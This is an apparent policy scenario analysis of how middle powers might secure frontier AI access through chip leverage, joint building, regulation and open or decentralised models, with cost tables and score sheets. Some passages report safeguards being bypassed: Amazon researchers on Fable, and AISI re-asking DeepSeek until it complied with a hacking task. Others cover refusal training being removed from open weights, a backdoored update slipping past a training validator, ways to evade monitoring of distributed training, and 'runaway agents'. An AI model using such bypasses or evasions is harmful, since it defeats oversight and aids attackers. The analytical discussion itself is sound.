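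Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, would prefer middle powers to bargain mainly with companies. A middle power would offer them data centres and insist that any model sold in the United States also be sold in its own market. A treaty with Washington could collapse over an unrelated quarrel, but a company with billions invested abroad would have reason to lobby for continued access. Trump has said he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which is a serious obstacle to this plan. Leicht also wants governments to screen foreign takeovers of memory, tool and manufacturing firms before AI makes these firms more valuable.

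Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* argues that the main obstacle is that governments outside the two superpowers don't grasp how fast AI is advancing, so they have little motivation to bargain. Even so, data centre contracts and takeover screening are the best of these proposals for a cautious government, because they would be useful if AI progress slowed and don't require several countries to act together. They give much weaker protection against an American president determined to cut off access.

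### Score sheet for supplier leverage

This branch occurs if, by the end of 2030, at least one of the four countries withholds or openly threatens to withhold chip supplies from the United States or China to win terms on AI for itself. Controls adopted at Washington's request don't count.

A company's obvious hedge is to stock more memory. If holding the extra stock costs $200 million and the chance of a cut-off is 10%, it would have to save the company $2 billion during a cut-off to break even. Savings that large are plausible for a company whose new data centres would otherwise stand empty, but less so for one that rents its compute. The warning times are rough judgements, apart from the MATCH Act's deadlines.

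| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |
| Decisions changed | License parts and servicing separately from machines; screen takeovers; agree compensation with other suppliers; ask for model access in data centre contracts | Hold more memory; use a second supplier; offer supplier countries the same models as American customers | Washington offers access before allies demand it. Beijing trains its own service engineers and stores parts |
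| Cost of the hedge | Low for licensing and screening; high for a compensation fund | Moderate: memory is expensive and becomes outdated | Low for access guarantees; high for domestic factories, which suppliers may see as a reason to act sooner |
| Signposts | The MATCH Act becomes law: five to eight months before American rules could apply. China makes DUV machines in volume: one to two years before Dutch leverage over it fades | A supplier government requires export licences for memory: a few months | Supplier countries agree to share retaliation costs: about a year. One links chip exports to model access in public: a few months |

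## Middle powers build or regulate frontier AI as a group

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced AI models, and US allies had no say in the decision. Countries that can't secure access by withholding chip supplies could still pool their money to build a frontier model, or set common rules for any company that sells AI in their markets.

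### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

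The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

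In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

Allied politicians treated the episode as a warning about dependence. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney: "It is never a good idea to have one option." Euronews (2026) reported that the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

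IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Washington wasn't targeting Europe, because export control was probably the only legal tool it had and Americans lost the models too. Anton Leicht similarly told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the ban did not give Americans better access than anyone else, but he said this on 19 June, a week before the government restored access for American organisations first. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the United States also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Allies therefore have more reason to worry about who gets access during a partial ban than about a total ban.

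The June ban gives the minister weighing a $2 billion backup system reason to raise the estimated chance of a cut-off. It is weaker evidence of how large the loss would be, because it was short and customers could fall back on older models. The backup would be worth much more in a long ban that also covered those models.

### The trusted-partners idea

Leaders of the G7 rich democracies met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, during the ban. Delegates discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Security experts feared that criminals could use a model like Mythos against banks, but no European bank had it at the time. Supporters argued that sharing models would help allies build better defences against rivals such as China, according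 to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

Such an exemption would let partners use a model, but Washington would still choose the partners and could presumably drop them. President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. In a joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study frontier AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Chatham House judged in *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) that France had achieved as much as anyone could have expected, but far less than the world needed.

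### What a shared frontier model would cost

At Davos in January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to work together so that larger powers couldn't coerce them one at a time. ECFR applied his appeal to AI and proposed a "capability club" led by the EU. Members would research alternatives to today's methods, give each other access to their supercomputers and offer the results to poorer countries. ECFR hopes a breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, would make frontier AI cheaper to develop, but it accepts that any new method would still need a lot of compute.

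In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that competing using methods that already work would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, a figure he calls an educated guess. The table gives a separate bottom-up estimate.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 3 million chips drawing 6 gigawatts, at $50 billion per gigawatt | $300 billion |
| Electricity | Two years at full power, at $80 per megawatt-hour | $8 billion |
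| Staff | 2,000 people at an average of $2 million a year | $16 billion |
| Data | $2 billion a year for licences and expert-written examples | $8 billion |
| Total | | $332 billion |

The number of chips comes from Leicht, and the chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they equal 7.5 million H100s, which is 1.5 times Google's entire stock as counted by Epoch AI. Each draws about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The price per gigawatt is the upper end of an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in The Information's sponsored article *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*. The electricity price, pay and data budget are assumptions, but doubling all three would add only $32 billion.

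Leicht's figure is about $170 billion higher. A project that had to outbid existing customers for chips, and then buy a newer generation halfway through, could easily spend the difference.

The project would also start years behind. A large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so one funded in early 2027 would probably finish its first full-scale model in 2029. A six-month training run on all 3 million chips, at 40% of their top speed, would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that the largest run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030, four times as many. Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so governments that spent 18 months negotiating would have to pay $800 billion.

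Existing efforts are far smaller. Mistral, the leading French AI company, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and Canada's Cohere raised $500 million that August. The two sums together are about 0.5% of Leicht's total. The EU plans to put €20 billion into AI "gigafactories", each with up to 100,000 advanced chips. Five of them would hold up to a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks the project needs.

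A frontier project by middle powers needs to match the spending of only one of the five big American companies, which expect to invest an average of $140 billion each in 2026. Leicht's figure of $125 billion a year is slightly less than that, and is about 0.5% of the combined yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Brookings says that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending dollar for dollar, which is true of the five companies' combined spending.

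Other groups are more optimistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of middle powers could feasibly produce frontier models. The Paris Peace Forum, presenting a memo by the Oxford group and others, cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that developers can get close to the frontier for much less money through clever design.

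Leicht doubts that following closely would stay cheap for long. A follower that does all its own research spends almost as much as the leader and ends up with a worse product. One that copies would be unable to keep up if American companies stopped releasing their best models. His argument depends on how much a few months' delay matters. Last year's model is good enough for a country that wants AI for its tax offices, but it is of little use to one that fears a decisive American advantage.

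The planning-value formula shows why finance ministries hesitate. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a lasting American cut-off, and the $500 billion would be wasted without one. To break even, the project would have to avoid $4.5 trillion of losses, about 18% of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. If the members recovered half their money by selling the model or renting out the chips, the figure would fall to $2.25 trillion. Leicht suggests treating the model like a warplane, which governments buy without expecting to recover the cost.

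### Who would decide, and where the machines would go

Leicht wants the project to copy the structure of an American AI company. Members would pay in all their money on the first day and could never take it back. Each government would appoint one official to deal with the company's board, and the engineers would otherwise work undisturbed. This would protect the project from changes of government and make leaving expensive, but parliaments would give up control of a very large sum. The members would also need a way to settle questions that engineers can't, such as whether to release a model with Mythos's hacking abilities.

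His ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first because they still hope for good terms from Washington, leaving the EU, Canada and Australia to start the project. They would have ASML's lithography machines but not South Korea's memory, so they would have less to offer or withhold if Washington refused to sell them chips.

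The US could also apply pressure through software. AI programmes now write much of the code at frontier companies, and the best programmes are American. Leicht thinks that without them, even well-paid engineers with plenty of chips would fall further behind. He also thinks American officials may not take the project seriously enough to stop it until the chips are running.

Speed should largely decide where the data centres go. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the same rate, delaying 6 gigawatts by a year would cost over $30 billion, several times the annual electricity bill. Carnegie ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive hosts. Finland and Canada also rank well, and Germany ranks last because projects there take the longest. Germany would probably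 be one of the largest contributors, so its government would have to justify to voters spending their money on data centres in Finland or Canada.

Middle powers' earlier attempts to build competitive AI have mostly been national. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* attributes their poor results to too little money, low pay, regulation and fragmented markets, and proposes a joint laboratory modelled on the European planemaker. Airbus itself nearly collapsed when the British government withdrew in 1969, three years before the first Airbus flew, but France and Germany carried on. Airbus could give each country part of an aircraft to build, whereas a frontier model needs a small group of engineers and a few very large sites, so there is less work to share among the countries paying for it.

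Finding customers has been another weakness. The think tank interface argues that the EU's gigafactories will succeed only if planners secure enough demand from the start, usually from an AI company that rents much of the capacity. A joint project could be that customer.

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that middle powers first form an alliance that uses their chip supplies to bargain for access to frontier AI, because this would cost far less than building a model together. If the bargaining failed, the members could use the same institutions to build one. But Washington could get individual members to leave either alliance, so the bargaining alliance would mostly be useful for finding out which members stay.

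### When a company obeys a foreign rule

Middle powers could instead use access to their markets as leverage. A government that can't order a Californian company to test its models can still ban the sale of untested models within its borders. The company will comply if its profit from that market exceeds the cost of following the rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $5 billion a year in the EU and $500 million each in Canada and Australia. If only Canada introduces a testing rule that costs $2 billion a year to follow, the company will leave Canada. If all three adopt the same rule, it can do the tests once and keep earning $6 billion a year before testing costs, so it will stay in all three. If they adopt three incompatible rules costing $2 billion each, it will follow the EU's and leave Canada and Australia. Smaller countries therefore gain most from copying an existing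 rule, even if they would have written a better one.

A common rule may do nothing for the rest of the world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the EU's AI rules will affect other countries. When the EU introduced its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems and had little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and write extra risk reports only for European customers. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for AI developers apply to the model itself, so following them everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining two versions. Rules about training and safeguards are therefore more likely to spread than rules about paperwork.

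Companies can also respond by withholding a single product. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority, then made changes and returned within about a month. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A company is most likely to leave for good if the market is small, if the rule would harm its business elsewhere, or if it expects Washington to make the regulator back down.

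None of this reaches a model that a company never sells, such as OpenBrain's Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

### What middle powers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. They included France, where Mistral is based, and Canada, where Cohere is based, because the estimated training compute of both companies' models is below the frontier. They looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

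As of 30 July 2026, sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Most duties applied to organisations that use AI rather than those that build it. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

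The study is a working paper, and its count gives minor and important provisions equal weight. These limitations don't easily account for its finding about evaluation. A common testing rule would currently start with the EU as its only member. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample, while ECFR notes that Japan and India prefer light regulation.

### The Call for Control

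On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop open safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region to get scientific expertise.
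- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

The official text lists 22 leaders and ministers, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some press lists include France, but the official one doesn't. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India are also missing, though other leaders can still sign. No companies signed, though companies did sign a separate call in Paris.

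The Call contains no deadline, penalty or limit on training. Only one of the four main suppliers of chips, memory and chipmaking tools, the Netherlands, signed it. A critic can fairly say that such declarations change nothing, because the signatories don't own the frontier models or control most of the chips. Leicht thinks that international agreements can't bind a US government determined to keep control of its own AI industry, and that middle powers should focus on how people use AI within their borders.

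Supporters of new institutions can reply that a crisis may suddenly make governments willing to act, and that governments will then have to use whatever organisations exist. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments agreed a treaty on warning each other about such accidents. They negotiated it through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was almost thirty years old. Schwab and colleagues report that Chatham House expects real coordination on AI to become possible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

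A more recent example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, while the EU was still asking for access to Mythos in mid-June. The institute's expertise got it early access even though Britain had no frontier model of its own, but it didn't stop British users from losing Fable. The case for building institutions early is therefore good when it means paying for skilled evaluators, but much weaker for a declaration that only asks states to explore creating one.

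### Score sheet for joint building and regulation

This branch occurs if, by the end of 2030, either at least three middle-power governments jointly fund and train a frontier model, or a frontier company changes or withdraws a model because of a binding testing rule shared by the EU and at least two other jurisdictions. The warning times are rough judgements.

| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
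|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |
| Decisions changed | Keep essential services able to switch models; hire evaluators; copy an existing testing rule instead of writing a new one | Prepare one set of tests for several regulators; build a way to restrict access by country without cutting everyone off | Washington decides in advance which allies a ban would exempt. Beijing prepares offers of models to countries that lose access |
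| Cost of the hedge | Low for evaluators and rules; moderate for backups; about $500 billion for a frontier model | Low for tests; moderate for checking users, some of whom will object | Low for exemptions, though leaks become more likely. Low for Beijing, but it would be helping possible competitors |
| Signposts | Several finance ministries commit money for four years: at least two years before a model. A second American ban exempts no allies: little or no warning | A country outside the EU passes a binding evaluation duty: one to two years. A joint project orders a million chips: about two years | Britain, Japan or South Korea joins a building project: two years or more. Signatories of the Call begin negotiating a treaty: several years |

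## Frontier AI trained and shared without a state or a single owner

A company can publish a model's weights for anyone to run, and strangers can train a model together on computers they own separately. Publishing has progressed much further than shared training, though people often treat the two as a single movement towards "open" or "decentralised" AI. Companies have already published models that are a few months behind the frontier. The largest model that strangers have trained together used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest company models of 2025.

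### How far open-weight models trail

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Major open models since 2024 have trailed by 64 to 175 days at release, with no steady trend.

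Other overall measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

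Open models trail further in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on the network attack. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different set of tests, so it's unclear whether the gap is still closing.

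The lag is the time defenders have to fix their systems before attackers get a model without working safeguards. In October, Epoch AI's researchers showed how attackers might use such a model. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out attacks that needed a single click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

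### Why nobody can recall a release

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor their use, ban them or take the model back.

Safeguards inside the model offer little protection either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times and it complied.

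A government order like the one that shut down Fable could stop official downloads of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but existing copies would keep working. This is the main reason a government worried about losing access would want the model, but it is also the main danger if the model can help people build weapons.

### Whose models they are

Most of the leading open models come from companies in China (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) or the United States (Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection), so publishing is less stateless than it looks. The main exception is France's Mistral, which released the weights of its Large 4 model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

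Washington or Beijing could therefore stop most future releases by giving orders to perhaps a dozen companies. Companies also change their minds about releasing models on their own. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed from April until October, when it published an open version. Alibaba, which has published many of its models, sells access to the new Qwen4-Max but doesn't let anyone download it, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

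Both governments have reasons to let releases continue. The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* argues that the country whose open models developers adopt could shape technical standards and the businesses that form around them. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Users can keep running a model they already have whatever either government decides, but they still depend on those governments to allow new releases.

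### How many owners can train one model

In each step of training, computers process a batch of data, work out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors, and make the changes. A large run has hundreds of thousands of steps. When many chips share the work, they normally combine their changes after every step, which is practical inside a data centre but far too slow over home internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

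DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, has the computers communicate much less often:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved.
4. The sites exchange these updates and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting model, and they all begin again.

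If θ is the starting model, θᵣ is site *r*'s copy after its own training, and there are *R* sites, the simplest version of the rule is:

new θ = θ − *α* × (1/*R*) × Σ(θ − θᵣ)

The number *α* sets how far the model moves each time. When *α* is 1, the new model is the average of all the sites' copies.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each. An update is then 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits, and takes about 27 minutes to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. The table assumes that each step takes ten seconds to calculate and that a site stops calculating while it sends an update.

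| Method | Calculating between exchanges | Sending | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send after every step, two bytes per parameter | 10 seconds | 27 minutes | 0.6% |
| Send every 500 steps, two bytes | 83 minutes | 27 minutes | 76% |
| Send every 500 steps, half a byte | 83 minutes | 7 minutes | 93% |

Receiving other sites' updates also takes time, but later versions of DiLoCo send the model in pieces while training continues, so sites spend much less time waiting.

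Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained with much stronger compression. Each site sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). This made each update about 2 gigabytes, 146 times smaller than if every number had been sent at 32 bits. An update of that size takes 16 seconds to upload at 1 gigabit per second. The sites exchanged updates every 30 training steps, keeping a record of what they had left out and adding most of it to their next update.

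Training copies of a model separately wastes compute, because the copies drift apart and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that if every further eightfold increase wasted the same share, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

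DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, so Covenant's participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few hobbyists own. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis instead split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and passed data from one stage to the next over the internet. Contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and each machine held only one stage. Although machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, the network achieved 63% of the efficiency of a data centre using H100s.

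Large companies can use the same methods to link their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, so a company wouldn't need to find that much electricity in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which sites don't wait for each other, so one can fail without stopping the rest. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions and matched the quality of training in a single data centre. Governments can still regulate such runs, even if they span a continent, because each has a single owner.

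### The largest runs so far

The table's training compute figures use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
| Consilience, first run | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
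| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable graphics card |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is roughly 1,000 times as many as were used to train Covenant-72B. The gap has probably widened since, and is now closer to 10,000 times if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year.

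Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, though it did slightly worse on some other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much data. Decentralisation therefore did little obvious damage to quality at this scale, but in 2026 Covenant-72B was still only about as good as a model from 2023.

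Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that growth and the frontier's both continued at the same rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But decentralised growth seems to have slowed sharply in 2026, unless somebody has completed a far larger run with little publicity. A twentyfold increase on Consilience would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Covenant-72B, which its developers in March called the largest such run to date, is less than twice the size of Consilience, and Pluralis's run in the summer was much smaller.

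A single large gift can support a much bigger training run, as the non-profit project Marin shows. In September it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. The run requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. The foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife donated compute for it, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Anyone can follow the training live, but the project depends on a donor whose fortune comes from an American chip company.

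### What reaching the frontier would take

A network would need about 80,000 H100s for six months to match Grok 4's training run, if it used them as efficiently as a data centre. If it were spread over 10,000 sites, it might need 480,000. The largest run in 2030 could be 400 times bigger than Grok 4's, if the projection of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is right. To match that run in six months, a network would need 32 million H100s even if decentralisation didn't reduce efficiency. That is about twice the world's entire stock of AI compute at the end of 2025.

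Epoch AI compares these needs with two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. A run that size would have been at the frontier in 2025 but would be about a seventieth the size of the frontier run projected for 2030. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop decentralised training from growing, but that networks are unlikely to gather enough compute to reach the frontier this decade.

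Bitcoin grew so much larger than Folding@home because it pays its participants. At $2 an hour per H100, renting the 80,000 chips for six months would cost about $700 million. Prime Intellect, one of the best-funded companies in the field, had raised a little over $150 million by July from investors including Nvidia, Intel and Dell, according to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Covenant rewarded its participants through a blockchain, but still had to lengthen its training schedule because too few joined.

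Pluralis hopes to raise the money by selling access. No participant in its network holds the whole model, so nobody can copy it, and users would have to pay the network. That may well be the best available solution to the funding problem, but it gives up the main advantage of open weights, because a customer who can't download the model can lose access to it.

Data is another constraint. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B learned mainly from public web text, whereas frontier companies can also pay for licences and expert-written examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well, suits a scattered network better because most of the work is making the attempts. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way. But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so its decentralised training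 still relied on a Chinese company's decision to publish. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

### Faulty and hostile participants

When anyone can join a network, some people may send useless updates to collect the reward, or harmful ones to ruin the model. In Covenant's system, a program called a validator applies a sample of the updates to the model and measures whether each one reduces the model's errors. It also checks whether each update helps more with the data the participant was supposed to use than with other data. If not, the participant loses points, because they probably copied someone else's work. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average.

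These checks should catch laziness and crude sabotage. They look less reliable against a patient attacker whose useful updates also train the model to misbehave when prompted with a particular phrase, because such a model could score normally on the validator's small samples.

The defences also bring back some central control. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. Pluralis operates the service that controls which machines may join and the servers that save the run's progress. A government that wanted to stop either run would therefore have an identifiable company to approach.

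### Spreading power and limiting AI

Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, calls decentralised networks a "third competitor" that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China, and suggests that the winner may not be a state. It cites the Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B training runs and says that critics' main objections have been overcome one by one. The two runs show that the method works, but not that a network can obtain the thousands of times more chips it would need to compete.

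The claim that publishing spreads power has much better support. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A hospital running an open model on its own machines would have kept working through the Fable ban. But the benefit goes mainly to those who can afford the chips, and it gives them no say in what the next model will be like.

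Critics worry that decentralised training would defeat any agreement to limit AI. It is a serious problem for the strict cap that people worried about superintelligence want, but a minor one for a looser cap. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Ten such clusters, linked over the internet, could reach its cap of 10²⁴ operations in about six months, or perhaps fifteen after allowing for the losses from separate training. Training Covenant-72B has already taken nearly half that much compute. Reaching a cap of 10²⁷ would take 10,000 hidden clusters, and possibly 60,000, which would be extremely hard to organise in secret.

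Barnett, who also works at MIRI, suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of a training run. Each option has weaknesses. Splitting a model between sites, as Pluralis does, would get around a memory limit, and stronger compression leaves less traffic to detect.

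Publishing a dangerous model threatens an agreement more than distributed training does. Barnett rates the spread of distributed training as difficult to reverse, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible, because inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster that could run it. A release is also easier to prevent, since governments can require companies to test a model before publishing it. They have been slow to do so. The Next Web reports that in August the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models didn't appear to cover open models.

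### Score sheet for decentralised training

This branch occurs if, by the end of 2030, computers with many independent owners train a model using at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run by a single company. Publishing a company's model doesn't count, because open-weight models near the frontier already exist and planners should account for them now.

Suppose an official puts the chance of this branch at 1% and spends $20 million over four years on tracking decentralised runs. To justify the spending, the work would have to save about $2 billion if the branch occurred. Savings that large are plausible if a training cap is in force and a secret run could break it, but without a cap the spending is hard to justify. For a middle-power government, storing open models is worthwhile whether or not the branch occurs, because the copies would also help if the US cut off access.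 The warning times are rough judgements.

| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |
| Decisions changed | Store the best open models and practise running essential services on them | Give defenders early access to new hacking abilities, on the assumption that open models will match them within months | Require tests before companies publish weights; write rules for linked small clusters into any training cap |
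| Cost of the hedge | Very low for storage; moderate for chips to run the models | Low, though early access can leak | Low for tests; high for monitoring small clusters, which would intrude on ordinary businesses |
| Signposts | Chinese companies stop publishing their best models: little or no warning, but stored copies still work | A decentralised run passes 10²⁵ operations: two years or more before one nears the frontier | A network can pay chip owners as much as cloud customers do: one to two years |

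## AI companies act as powers across borders

Frontier companies train far larger models than any network of volunteers can, and they already make the kinds of decisions about those models that governments usually make about dangerous technologies. In this branch, companies rather than states would decide how fast AI advances, who tests it and which countries may use it.

### What a company controls and what it lacks

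AI companies decide who gets their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and who tests them. An opinion column in The National says that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic withheld its latest model from Britain's AI safety institute for the first time. The claim is unconfirmed, and the institute helped test Fable 5 in June. If the claim is true, even a government with skilled testers depends on a company's goodwill to test its models.

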